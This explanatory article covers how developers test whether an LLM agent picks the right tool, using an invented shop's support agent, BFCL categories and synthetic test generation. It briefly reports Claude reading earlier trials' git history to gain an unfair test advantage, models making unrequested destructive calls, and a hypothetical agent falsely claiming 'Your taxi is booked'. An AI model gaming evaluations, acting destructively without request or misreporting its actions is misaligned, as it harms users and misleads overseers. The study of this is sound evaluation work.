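# Testing whether an LLM agent picks the right tool: intent-to-tool unit tests and what their pass rates show

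## What is an intent-to-tool test?

An intent-to-tool test checks whether an AI agent picks the right action for a request in ordinary language. A developer writes down a request and the action that should follow, sends the request to the agent, and compares the agent's action with the expected one. Repeating this for a few dozen requests gives a pass rate, which can weigh heavily in the decision to release a new version.

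A large language model (LLM) by itself only produces text. It can write "your refund is on its way", but it can't issue the refund. An agent is an LLM and the software that lets it call tools in a loop. A tool is a function that the software can run when the model requests it, such as a database lookup or a payment.

### How an agent calls a tool

Take an invented online shop with a support agent that answers customers' messages. The agent has six tools:

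| Tool | Description the model receives | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| get_order_status | Look up where an order is and when it should arrive | order_id |
| search_help_articles | Search the shop's help pages | query |
| request_refund | Ask for a refund on an order | order_id, reason |
| cancel_order | Cancel an order that has not shipped yet | order_id |
| update_address | Change the delivery address of an order | order_id, new_address |
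| escalate_to_human | Pass the conversation to a member of staff | reason |

A customer types "Where is my order 4417?" Then:

1. The software sends the model the customer's message along with the descriptions of all six tools.
2. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that consists of a name, get_order_status, and an argument, order_id 4417.
3. The software reads the call and runs the shop's lookup code with that number.
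4. The software sends the result back to the model (shipped Tuesday, due Friday), together with everything that came before it.
5. The model writes a reply to the customer, or makes another tool call, and then the loop goes round again.

OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes the same five steps. It also says that a response can contain no call, one call or several, so the software has to handle any number.

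The model doesn't run tools itself, so step 3 is easy to misunderstand when people talk about models "using" them. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations, the model determines when and how to call them, and the developer's code runs them (for a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers do this). For get_order_status, the model receives only the tool's name, a text description and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments and their types. It never receives the tool's code, only the result after the code runs.

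The model's choice between cancel_order and request_refund depends on a couple of lines of text that a developer wrote. OpenAI suggests an "intern test" for those lines, which is to check whether a person could use the function correctly given only what the model got. Because the software puts the tool descriptions into the model's input, rewording one can change which tool the model picks even if the tool itself stays the same.

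Most of this is the same whichever company's model is used. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard by which servers offer tools to agents. Its specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), also includes a name, a description and an input schema in a tool definition. The page describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and call them on its own, but recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. The standard lets a server change its list of tools over time. It also recommends that the software return errors, such as a badly formatted date, to the model so it can correct the call and retry, which means one request can produce a wrong call followed by a right one.

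*Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (Rezagholizadeh and Samiee, 2026) gives the usual formal definition of the task. A catalogue T = {T₁, …, T_K} holds K tools, each with a name, description and schema. Given a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the catalogue and a user's utterance u, the model must produce an ordered sequence of calls c₁, …, c_m. Each call cᵢ is a pair ⟨nameᵢ, argsᵢ⟩, and each name must come from the catalogue. In the shop example, K is 6. For the question about order 4417, m is 1 and c₁ is ⟨get_order_status, {order_id: 4417}⟩. If the customer only writes "Hello", m should be 0.

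### From a request to a test

The intent is what the user wants done, as distinct from the words they use to ask for it. "Where is my order 4417?" and "any news on 4417?" share an intent. A test case pairs one particular wording with the call that serves the intent behind it:

| Request | Expected call |
|---|---|
| Where is my order 4417? | get_order_status, order_id 4417 |

Each row in an intent-to-tool test pairs a customer's message with an expected call, which is the tool name and arguments that the row's author judged correct. For example, *Evals for WebMCP* (Kulikowski, 2026), a Google Chrome guide for websites that offer tools to visitors' agents, pairs "I'd like a small pizza" with a call to set_pizza_size, size "Small". In a sample file from Red Hat's *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026), a question about the return policy for electronics should lead to the knowledge_base tool,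 and "Hello" should lead to an empty list. "Hello" is a no-call row, where the agent should call no tool because none fits, none is needed, or the customer has left out something the agent must know first.

The suite is all the rows, plus the code that runs and scores them. The shop's suite will have 20 rows. A grader is the rule or model that decides whether a run passes. For order 4417, it can be a few lines of code that compare two names and two numbers. A trial is one run of the agent on a row. The distinction between row and trial matters because a model's output varies, so the same row can pass in one trial and fail in another.

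Every trial produces a transcript, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results, and an outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. An intent-to-tool test checks the call in the transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the source of most of this vocabulary, illustrates the difference between transcript and outcome with a flight-booking agent. The transcript may end with the agent announcing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, the shop's agent can call request_refund with the right order number while the payment service is down. The transcript will then contain a perfect call, but the customer will have no refund.

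### What the "unit" is

A unit test usually checks a piece of code rather than an agent's choice of tool. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), a paper from BMW and Amazon Web Services, quotes the textbook definition of a unit as "the smallest testable piece of software". The test feeds that piece various inputs and checks the outputs. For get_order_status, it would call the function directly with 4417, against a practice database, and check that the answer is "shipped". Because no language model is involved, the test can keep passing while the agent sends every question about a late parcel to search_help_articles.

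Agent developers also often keep the agent's software and replace the model with a mock, a stand-in with the same interface that returns answers the tester scripted beforehand. LangChain, a popular agent framework, calls this a unit test in its *Unit testing* documentation. Such tests are fast and free, and they give the same result every time. They also catch bugs in the code that reads the model's response or handles an unknown tool name.

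Mocked tests can't catch a bad choice of tool, because the tester has already made the choice. Nebula's tutorial *How to Test AI Agent Tool Calls with Pytest* includes a test that sends the agent the message "test input" three times. The mock responds once with a documentation search, once with a support ticket about a bug and once with a high-priority ticket about an outage. All three cases pass, so the customer's words have no effect on the result. The sample agent also has three tools in its code but describes only two of them to the model. A real model would have no information about the third, send_notification, yet a mocked test that scripted a call to it would pass. Nebula acknowledges the limit in a table near the end, which lists whether the LLM picks the right tool among the things the approach does not test.

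Kohl and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for events in Munich and the model is mocked. They describe the test, a bit loosely, as confirming that the agent invoked a specific tool with correct parameters. It does confirm this, but the mock's script supplied the tool name and parameters, so the result is about the software around the model.

The unit in an intent-to-tool test is the model's decision about which tool to call, if any, and with what arguments, given a particular request and set of tool descriptions. The test has to run the real model, but it can replace the tool's own code with a stub that returns, for example, a canned order status. Red Hat also describes this decision as happening inside the model, outside the developer's code, and gives an example of what goes wrong when nobody tests it. A team ships an update, every unit test passes, and in production the agent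 starts running a web search whenever someone says hello.

The tools on offer and how much the developer leaves to the model both affect what counts as part of that decision. Kulikowski recommends testing tools in isolation, but with every tool available at that point in the list, so the pizza row also includes the tools for toppings and style. This is sensible because a shop agent with get_order_status as its only tool would be unlikely to fail the question about order 4417. OpenAI advises against making the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the customer has clicked on order 4417 before typing, the shop's code can supply the number, and a row about that request then tests only the choice of tool.

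The name "unit test" is debatable. LangChain puts tests that call a real model under *Integration testing*, and Kohl and colleagues class the check for the right tool and parameters as an integration test because it involves two components working together. Red Hat says "behavioral test", and Anthropic says "eval". The argument for "unit" is that each test covers one request and one small decision, checked by a simple rule. A test from the BMW paper is about as large as a test can be and still fit that description. A caller to a driver-assistance agent gives his name and a new phone number and asks to have his data updated. The test passes if the transcript includes a call to get_customer_information and a call to update_customer_information with the new number and the right customer ID.

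### Where "intent" comes from

The term "intent" is older than LLM agents. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee recount that in earlier chatbots and voice assistants, a classifier matched the user's sentence to one of a small set of intents, and a second component filled the "slots", such as the recipient of a message or the time of an alarm. Developers building on Google's Dialogflow or Amazon's Lex began by collecting example sentences for each intent.

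*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) defines intent classification as identifying which of a fixed set of actions the user wants to take. Its dataset has 23,700 queries and 150 intents, and parts of it closely resemble an intent-to-tool suite. "Move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" is labeled TRANSFER, and "How are my sports teams doing" is labeled OUT-OF-SCOPE, an earlier form of the no-call row. The best classifier got at least 96% of the in-scope queries right, but no system caught more than 66% of the out-of-scope ones.

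LLMs replaced the fixed labels with an open list of tools. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong et al., 2026) traces the change through designs such as MRKL, which used the language model as a router that hands subproblems to specialised modules, and ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result. ReAct needed only a prompt, with no retraining. A developer can add a seventh tool to the shop by writing a name, a description and a schema, and the model can call it from the next message.

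*Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) examines whether a separate intent-recognition step is still useful, and notes that LLMs can handle requests that nobody defined as an intent. It also reports that LLMs were less accurate than specialised systems at tracking the slots and values a user had provided, which is a reason to check arguments as well as tool names. A label is either right or wrong, but an argument such as the customer's reason in request_refund can be acceptably worded in many ways.

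Training an intent classifier required labelled sentences, so a team using the old method already had material for a test. Larson and colleagues collected 100 training queries for each of 150 intents and another 30 per intent for testing, which gave 4,500 test queries, not counting the out-of-scope ones. An LLM agent can work to some degree without any labelled examples, so it has a test table only if a developer writes one, and that table is likely to be short.

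### Three claims a pass rate might support

The pass rate is the share of trials that the grader passes, or the share of rows if each row is run once. If the shop's agent passes 18 of its 20 rows, its pass rate is 90%. Its developer might want to use that number to support any of three claims.

The most modest use of a row is as a regression test, which a developer keeps to check that something that worked in the last version still works. Anthropic expects a suite of such tests to pass at nearly 100%, so after two failures a developer would check whether those same rows passed last week. Kohl and colleagues recommend testing again after any change to the prompt, the tools, the knowledge base or the model. Model updates are the awkward case because they can change the agent's choices without leaving any code change to review.

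A developer comparing two prompts or two models wants to claim that the new version is better, perhaps because it passes 18 rows and the old one passed 16. To measure an improvement, the suite needs rows that the agent still fails. Anthropic advises starting with tasks the agent struggles with, since a pass rate of 100% can't rise.

The shop's owner actually cares about another claim, that the agent is reliable. This claim covers requests outside the table and the same request on a different day. For agents that deal with customers, Anthropic suggests a stricter figure, pass^k, the probability that all k trials on the same task pass. If the 90% pass rate did carry over to a shop that gets 1,000 messages a day, about 100 of them would lead to the wrong action, and some of those actions would cancel orders that people wanted.

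## How is a suite written and run?

### Collecting the requests

Most teams already have the requests they need for a first suite. Anthropic recommends starting with the requests developers already test by hand before each release, then adding failures from the bug tracker and support queue, beginning with those that affect users most. It suggests 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early in an agent's development a prompt change usually has an effect large enough for a small suite to show. A mature agent may need more and harder tasks.

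The shop's developer takes "Where is my order 4417?" and "Hello" from their own checks, and adds another row from a complaint by a customer whose parcel went to an old address. The developer should copy the customer's message as typed, except for personal details, because tidying it up would change the test.

Logs are the other main source of test cases. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends logging everything during development so that developers can search the logs for test cases, and it lists datasets that don't match production traffic as a common mistake. This conflicts slightly with Anthropic's advice, because a table built from failures has far more awkward requests than an ordinary day's messages. Such a table is good for finding faults, but its pass rate can't be used to estimate how often customers get the right action. A random sample from the logs is better for that,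 though half of it may be versions of "where is my order?"

### Writing the expected calls

GitHub's *Measuring what matters* describes the tests for the company's MCP server, which lets agents work with code repositories. One test pairs a question about how many issues people created in April 2025 with an expected call to list_issues that gives the repository and a start date of 1 April. The call has no end date, so the model still has to leave out May's issues when it reads the result. The test's writer has to know what the tool can do as well as what the user wants.

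Here is half of the shop's table:

| Row | Request | Expected call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where is my order 4417? | get_order_status, order_id 4417 |
| 2 | has 4402 shipped yet | get_order_status, order_id 4402 |
| 6 | How long do I have to send something back? | search_help_articles, query about the returns period |
| 9 | Order 4431 arrived broken and I want my money back | request_refund, order_id 4431, reason: arrived broken |
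| 11 | Cancel order 4425 please | cancel_order, order_id 4425 |
| 13 | Send 4440 to 12 Mill Lane, Leeds instead | update_address, order_id 4440, new_address 12 Mill Lane, Leeds |
| 15 | I want to talk to a real person | escalate_to_human, reason: customer asked |
| 16 | Hello | none |
| 18 | Cancel my order | none (ask which order) |
| 20 | What is the capital of France? | none |

Of the 20 rows, 8 require a lookup, 7 require a change (a refund, a cancellation, a new address or a handoff of the conversation) and 5 are no-call rows. Row 18 is a no-call row because none of the six tools can find an order without its number, so the agent has to ask for it.

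A developer can also record expected calls instead of writing them. In Google's *Evaluating Agents with ADK*, a tutorial for the company's agent framework, the developer chats with a customer-service agent, inspects the calls it made, and saves the session as the expected result. This is quick, but the expected calls come from the agent under test. Google points out that a recorded session should pass 100% when replayed straight away. Later replays can show whether the agent's behaviour has changed, but only a careful check by the developer can establish that the recorded calls were right.

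Hand-written tests can also leave unclear which calls are required. In the same tutorial, the hand-written refund row lists a single call, issue_refund, but the troubleshooting advice treats a refund without an earlier order lookup as a logic error. An agent that skipped the lookup would still pass the row. Somebody has to decide whether the lookup is required before the result means much.

### Checking the rows

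That is a good reason to have a second person label each request without seeing the first person's answer. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on it. Suppose row 9 originally read "Order 4431 arrived broken". The developer marks it as a refund, but a colleague from the support desk marks it as a no-call row, because the customer may want a replacement. Both readings are fair, so they add "and I want my money back" to the request. Without the addition, some agents would have failed the row despite making a sensible choice.

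Published benchmarks contain many faulty verdicts. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed 496 tasks from four well-known tool-calling benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 (18.5%). Some of the disagreements came from wrong expected answers, others from rigid graders or unreliable model judges. The review took 89 hours of annotators' time, about 10.8 minutes per task. At that rate, reviewing the shop's table would take a little over three and a half hours. It would probably take less, because the experts read whole transcripts and most of the shop's rows have one call.

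Next, the developer adds a reference solution, which is a known correct answer, and checks that the grader passes it. A pass shows that the row is solvable and that the grader works. In Anthropic's experience, when an agent fails a row in every one of many trials, the fault is more often in the row than in the agent.

Broken rows can also pass every time, and those are harder to notice. *Single-Turn Evaluations*, a chapter of an online programming book, has a five-row sample suite for an agent that handles files. One no-call row has the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and a forbidden list containing all four file tools. But the data file names the list forbiddenTools, and the loading code looks for forbidden_tools. The loader therefore finds no list, and the grader gives full marks when the list is missing. The agent could delete a file in response to the question and still pass.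 Testing each row with a deliberately wrong call, as well as the reference solution, would expose this error in seconds.

### Fixing the setup

A result applies only to the model version, system prompt and tool list that were tested, so the developer should save all three with it. A general model name may not identify the version, because providers sometimes point the same name at a newer one. GitHub found that small edits, such as tightening a description or merging two similar tools, can shift results a lot.

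Even changes made only for testing can affect the result. Microsoft's *How to test agent skills without hitting real APIs* (2026) discusses agents that follow an instruction file containing web addresses. If a developer replaces the real address in that file with a local one to use a fake server, the model reads different text from the text that will ship. Microsoft's alternative is a proxy, a program that intercepts requests to the real address and answers them itself, so the file stays the same.

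Each trial should also start from a clean state. If one trial cancels order 4425, the next shouldn't find it already cancelled. Anthropic describes internal tests in which Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the saved record of code changes) from earlier trials. Google's sample suite has a milder version of this problem, since one row's expected reply lists order ORD-102 as already refunded and another row is a request to refund it. Google's test script resets the practice data before the suite runs, but resetting it before every row would be safer.

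### Three ways to run a row

The developer also has to decide what happens when the model makes a call.

| | Stop at the first response | Return a mocked result | Use a live server |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the call | The software records it and stops | A stand-in sends back a prepared result and the loop continues | The real service runs it |
| What a run can catch | Wrong tool, wrong arguments, needless calls | Also wrong later calls and poor handling of errors | Also changed APIs, missing permissions, slow or failing services |
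| What it costs | One model request per trial | More model requests, and work to build and update the stand-in | More model requests, service fees, and changes to real data |

GitHub's tests and the programming book's tests both stop at the agent's first response. This is the cheapest method, and it isolates the decision being tested. However, GitHub says its pipeline handles only single calls, and that testing longer sequences would require running the tools or mocking them. Stopping early can also penalise a careful agent. The cancel_order tool works only on orders that haven't shipped, so an agent might reasonably check the status of 4425 before cancelling it. Its first response would then contain only the status check, and row 11 would fail.

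Mocking tool results lets the developer see what the agent does next. Kulikowski gives the example of a user who wants the same coffee as last month. A mocked order history returns a product ID, and the test checks whether the model puts that ID in the new order. In another example, a customer orders a pizza with a promo code, the discount call fails, and the agent carries on and charges full price. To test how the agent responds to the failed call, the developer can make the earlier calls directly, without a model, and start the test from there.

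Mocks are hard to keep accurate. Microsoft warns that a fake server with more than a handful of endpoints soon stops matching the real one. The benchmark *ClawsBench* (2026) has mock versions of Gmail, Slack and three other services. Its developers compared the mocks' responses with responses captured from real accounts, and as a result fixed 11 recurring classes of bug and documented 65 quirks of the real services. A mock written quickly from memory is likely to contain errors. *MultiVerse* (2026), another benchmark with simulated services, leaves out outages and quota errors by default, so its scores don't measure how an agent recovers from them.

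The payments company Block takes a middle route, described in its *Testing Pyramid for AI Agents*. It records a real session with an MCP server once and replays it in later tests, which gives realistic results without the instability of live calls. However, the recording only contains results for the calls made during that session. Block can also record and replay the model's responses, but then, as with any scripted model, the test no longer covers the choice of tool.

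Running the suite against live servers is the most realistic option, but it also causes the most trouble. Microsoft calculates that 50 scenarios on 3 models with 5 repetitions make at least 750 API calls, not counting reruns after a prompt change. If the shop ran its table five times against the real system, the 7 rows that change something would produce 35 refunds, cancellations, address changes and handovers to staff. Scores can also change because a colleague edited a record between runs. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, decided against live tools because of rate limits, the risk to customer data, and the frequent lack of a separate test environment. Unless the shop has a full test copy of its order system, live runs make sense for the 8 lookup rows and perhaps nothing else.

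### Reading the result and setting a threshold

The shop's developer runs each row once and stops at the first response. The agent passes 18 of 20 rows, including all 15 with an expected call and 3 of the 5 no-call rows. It fails row 18 because it calls cancel_order with an order number that the customer never gave, and row 20 because it searches the help pages for the capital of France.

The 90% pass rate counts these two failures equally, although one wastes a second and the other could cancel a stranger's order. The developer can see the difference only because the software saved the transcripts. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts, partly to check that the failures are fair. If row 20 had contained the spelling mistake from the programming book, the pass rate would have been 95%, and the developer could have found the mistake only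 by reading the transcript of a passing row.

A threshold determines whether the result is good enough to release the agent. Google's sample sets a minimum score of 0.8 for the tool calls and 0.5 for the wording of the reply, and a short script lets the team's build system block a deployment when the agent falls below them. If the shop required 90% overall, this version would ship. A better rule would also forbid any row from ending in an unrequested change to an order, so row 18 alone would block the release.

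Companies disagree about how often to do this. OpenAI recommends running evals on every change. Block keeps live models out of its automatic checks because it finds them too expensive, slow and flaky, and it runs its benchmarks on demand. The cost objection is weak for a suite like the shop's, which needs 20 model requests. Flakiness is a more serious problem. If each of 20 rows passed 99% of the time, independently of the others, a rule that all must pass would block about 18% of releases even when nothing was wrong with them (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). Rerunning a failed row a few times before blocking a release would remove many of these false alarms, though it could also let an occasional real fault through.

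### Capability suites and regression suites

Anthropic separates regression suites from capability suites, which measure what an agent can do and so start out with many failing rows.

The shop's table mixes regression and capability tests. Its 18 passing rows fit in a regression suite. The other two belong in a capability suite, along with harder requests that the developer expects the agent to get wrong today. When an agent passes a capability suite reliably, the suite can "graduate", in Anthropic's word, and become a regression suite that the team runs continuously. Descript, whose agent edits video, keeps separate suites for capability and regression testing.

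A capability suite that has become too easy can hide a model's improvement. Qodo, a code-review startup, was at first unimpressed by Anthropic's Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks, and it had to build new ones. Someone therefore has to keep adding test cases. Anthropic suggests that product managers and customer-support staff can do this, since they often know better than engineers what a good result looks like.

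### Generating rows from tool specifications

A new agent has no failures or logs to draw on, and a language model can write the rows instead. Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026), in *Agent Seer*, describe a system from Apple that builds test scenarios from nothing more than an MCP tool specification. It works in four stages:

1. A model reads each tool's name, description and arguments, and writes a fuller explanation of what the tool does and why someone would use it.
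2. From these explanations, the model invents user requests, each with an ordered list of expected calls and their arguments. If some tools don't appear in any scenario, a second prompt names them and requests more.
3. The model makes up a plausible result for every call, to serve as a mock.
4. Where a scenario is long enough, the model splits it into several turns of conversation, with later messages that refer to the made-up results.

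Given the shop's specification, such a system might produce the user request "Please cancel order 58213, I chose the wrong size", the matching cancel_order call, and a confirmation for the mock to return.

The Apple team generated 337 scenarios for seven sets of tools, including Slack, Git and the Redis database. To validate them, the team had a second, stronger model from the same family score the expected calls, and the average for tool calling was 0.911 out of 1. This score measures the quality of the answer key, not how well an agent would do on the tests. A judge model from another company gave almost the same average, and the two judges' scores for individual records correlated at 0.79, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one model family. But both models could miss the same errors, and no human experts checked the scenarios, which the team acknowledges as a gap.

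Only 42% of the records had perfect arguments. The rest fell short mostly because of wrong values, and a wrong value in the answer key makes a correct agent fail. In three Git scenarios, the expected call was a real Git command that wasn't among the available tools, so no agent could have passed. The system also made up each mocked result separately, so an ID returned by one call may not match the ID in the next. The scenarios used every tool in the six smaller sets, but only 56% of the 64 tools in the largest.

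A bigger worry for the shop is that the generated rows leave out no-call rows, where the agent should not call any tool. In their published prompts, Karumuri and colleagues ask for function calls in every scenario and never ask for no-call rows. Both of the shop agent's failures were on no-call rows, so it would have scored 100% on a generated suite of the same quality as the shop's other 15 rows.

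Logged requests are also messier. OpenAI's list of awkward inputs includes typos, several requests in one message, and a message containing only "returns". A model that writes requests from a specification has no data on the shop's customers. It will probably produce few requests that the tools can't serve, and its output won't show which requests are common. *Agent Seer* deliberately spreads its scenarios across the tools, while real customers may ask mostly about late parcels.

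Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, offer ways to measure such gaps. They check whether synthetic rows are valid (the calls do what the request says), faithful (similar to real data) and diverse. One of their measures of faithfulness compares how often each tool appears in the two datasets, using the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |pₜ − qₜ|

Here pₜ is tool t's share of the calls in the real data and qₜ is its share in the synthetic data. Suppose get_order_status makes up 60% of the shop's real calls and the other five tools make up 8% each, while a generated suite uses all six equally. The distance is then about 0.43, so about 43% of the generated calls would have to go to a different tool for the proportions to match.

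Synthetic rows can score well on validity but poorly on faithfulness. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, travel requests from a small Llama model scored 0.98 for validity and 0.71 for faithfulness, while GPT-4o-mini's scored 0.99 and 0.94. The "real" data in that experiment was a published benchmark, so the gap between synthetic requests and actual customers' messages could be wider.

A company that has transcripts of real conversations can base its tests on them. Laskar and colleagues, at the communications company Dialpad, used a model to extract the steps that human support staff had taken in about 350,000 conversations, and grouped them into 858 workflows. Automatic filtering and expert review reduced these to 80, from which a model wrote 1,800 test scenarios. The tasks therefore came from real customers, though the customers in the tests were synthetic. The team then kept 500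 scenarios for which GPT-5.5 could successfully produce a conversation. This removes broken tests, but probably also some of the hardest ones.

For a shop that hasn't opened yet, generated rows are a reasonable way to give every tool a test. The developer would still have to write the no-call rows by hand and replace the invented requests with real ones as customers' messages come in.

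## Which kinds of request should a suite cover?

Both of the shop agent's failures were on no-call rows, so adding more rows that need a tool call wouldn't have exposed them. The developer needs to list the kinds of request customers can make before writing new rows.

### Nine kinds of request

The shop's 20 rows fall into nine kinds. Here is one row of each:

| Kind | Row | Request | Expected call | Rows of this kind |
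|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obvious tool | 1 | Where is my order 4417? | get_order_status, order_id 4417 | 10 |
| Similar tools | 12 | I've changed my mind about 4438 and it hasn't shipped yet | cancel_order, order_id 4438 | 2 |
| Independent calls | 5 | Where are 4417 and 4402? | get_order_status, once for each order | 1 |
| Dependent calls | 8 | Is 4436 late? If it is, do I get the delivery fee back? | get_order_status, order_id 4436, then search_help_articles if it is late | 1 |
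| Several turns | 14 | Change the address on 4433 (the agent asks for the new address, and the customer gives 8 Park Road, York) | update_address, order_id 4433, new_address 8 Park Road, York | 1 |
| Missing information | 18 | Cancel my order | none (ask which order) | 1 |
| No suitable tool | 17 | Book me a taxi for 6 pm | none (say it can't) | 1 |
| No tool needed | 16 | Hello | none | 2 |
| Must refuse | 19 | 4409 is my neighbour's order. Cancel it | none (refuse) | 1 |

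An agent could easily call request_refund for row 12, since the customer presumably wants the money back. But cancel_order is the better choice because its description is "Cancel an order that has not shipped yet". If the two descriptions fail OpenAI's intern test, the developer should rewrite them before blaming the model.

The two lookups in row 5 don't depend on each other, so the agent can request both in one response, in either order. In row 8, the help search makes sense only after the lookup shows that the parcel is late. The shop's suite stops at the first response, so it checks only the lookup. Checking the search would take two mocked lookup results, one with a late parcel and one with an on-time parcel, where the agent shouldn't search.

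For row 14, the developer writes the start of the conversation, including the agent's request for the address, and tests the tool call that follows the customer's last message. The row therefore tests only one decision. It can't show whether the agent would have asked for the address, because the developer wrote that question.

Rows with no suitable tool are hard to write for this shop because escalate_to_human fits almost any request. For example, none of the six tools can add a scarf to an existing order, but handing the customer over to staff would be a good response. Row 17 is fairly safe as a no-tool row because nobody at the shop can book a taxi.

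The call in row 19 would work, since the tool exists and the customer has given the number, but the shop's rules forbid the cancellation. The system prompt has to state that customers can only change their own orders. Otherwise, the row tests whether the agent can guess the rules.

### The Berkeley leaderboard's categories

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, has the fullest public list of kinds of request. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) combines functions and requests written by experts with ones contributed by users. The project's package page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists four versions. Version 1 had simple, multiple and parallel calls. Version 2 added "live" rows from companies and open-source contributors, and version 3 added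 conversations with several turns. Version 4, which Gorilla announced in July 2025, added web search, memory and a test of how sensitive models are to format.

EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a page from a toolkit that runs the benchmark, counts 5,106 rows in 22 categories:

| Category | What the model has to do | Other rows | Live rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Make one call with the only function on offer | 550 | 258 |
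| Multiple | Choose one function from several | 200 | 1,053 |
| Parallel | Call one function several times | 200 | 16 |
| Parallel multiple | Make several calls, choosing among functions | 200 | 24 |
| Irrelevance | Make no call, because no function fits | 240 | 884 |
| Relevance | Make a call, because some function fits | – | 16 |
| Multi-turn | Handle a conversation with several requests | 800 | – |
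| Web search | Find answers online | 200 | – |
| Memory | Store and retrieve facts | 465 | – |

The counts are very uneven. With only 16 live relevance rows, each row is worth 6.25 percentage points. *TOUMAII* (2026) includes BFCL results for IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 before and after extra training. Its relevance score was 81.25% at first and 87.5% after four of the eight training runs, a difference of one row (14 correct instead of 13).

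The 800 multi-turn rows come from only 200 conversations, which *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes. The conversations use eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel agency, with 128 functions in total. Each conversation has four versions. The base version gives the model everything it needs, the second withholds a necessary function for one turn, the third leaves a necessary value out of one of the user's messages, and the fourth adds a lot of extra material to read. The user's messages are scripted, so the next one arrives regardless of what the model has written.

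BFCL covers most of the shop's nine kinds of request, but none of its 22 categories is for requests that the agent must refuse. It also gives no credit for asking permission. Kovalenko and Redchych found that in 322 of the 734 turns in the base conversations, the reference answer deletes, sends, buys or does something else hard to undo, always without checking first. The shop needs its own policy on when the agent should check. If the agent should ask "Are you sure?" before it cancels anything, the expected first response to row 11 ("Cancel order 4425 please") is a question, so the row becomes a no-call row.

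The formula for the overall score in version 4, as EvalScope gives it, is:

Overall = 0.4 × Agentic + 0.3 × Multi-turn + 0.1 × Live + 0.1 × Non-live + 0.1 × Hallucination

"Agentic" means web search and memory, and "Hallucination" means the irrelevance rows. Live relevance doesn't count toward the overall score. The single-turn rows with an expected call make up about half of the benchmark but only a fifth of the score. A model that made a call on every irrelevance row would lose only 10 points out of 100. A team building something like the shop's agent should therefore look at the category scores and mostly ignore the overall figure.

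### Which categories are nearly solved?

The easiest single-turn categories leave little room for improvement. The small model in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) gets 95.5% of simple Python calls right. *TOUMAII* reports that Granite 4.1 scores 87% on non-live single-turn calls and 77% on live ones, but only 34% on memory and 23% on multi-turn conversations. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) also notes that a model can be close to the ceiling on non-live rows and still fail in conversations. Since models this small do so well on single calls, those rows probably reveal little about the difference between two leading models.

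In November 2026, Kovalenko and Redchych published these multi-turn scores, in per cent:

| Model | Base | Missing function | Missing parameter | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0 | 72.0 | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5 | 66.5 | 55.5 | 66.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0 | 49.5 | 42.5 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 46.5 | 35.5 | 31.5 |

Their $100 budget for commercial models didn't cover Anthropic's larger ones, so the best current scores may well be higher. All four models score 12 to 17 points lower when a parameter is missing than on the base conversations. Stanford AIMS's *BFCL*, an entry in a database of benchmarks, lists the benchmark as not saturated, which is fair for the whole benchmark but not for simple Python calls.

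Llama-xLAM-2-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, surprisingly beats Claude Sonnet 5.5 in every column. This is partly because BFCL's multi-turn check compares the final state of the simulated services and ignores most extra calls. In the base conversations, Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 48 unrequested destructive calls and Sonnet made 17. When Kovalenko and Redchych counted conversations with such calls, or with needlessly repeated writes, as failures, Sonnet led 69.0% to 62.5%.

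### Calling too often or too seldom

A suite in which every row needs a tool call can make an agent worse. Anthropic learned this when it built tests for web search in Claude.ai. If every row needs a search, a version that searches for almost everything gets full marks, and a team that keeps adjusting its prompt to raise the score will drift towards that version. Anthropic wrote some rows that need a search and some that don't. Claude should search to answer a question about the weather, but answer "who founded Apple?" from what it already knows. Getting the balance right still took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests.

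Training can shift a model in the same direction. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, fine-tuning raised the small model's multi-turn score from 21.9% to 26.6%, but its score on non-live irrelevance rows fell from 88.8% to 75.0%. The four training runs that gave Granite its one extra relevance row also cut its irrelevance score from 76% to between 66% and 69%. In both cases, testing only the call rows would have shown an improvement.

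A model passes an irrelevance row by making no call, whatever it writes instead. If the shop's agent answered row 17 with "Your taxi is booked", this kind of grader would pass it. Many irrelevance rows are also easy. In one shown on EvalScope's page, the user wants the area of a triangle and the only available function calculates body mass index.

Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, built a benchmark that checks what the model does when it doesn't call. They took live rows from BFCL's version 2 and kept the ones that no model could answer without a tool. Then they had a language model write two altered copies of most of the rows:

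- The original request needs a tool call.
- One copy leaves out a required argument, so the model should ask for it.
- The other copy asks for something related that the tool can't do, so the model should say it is unable to help.

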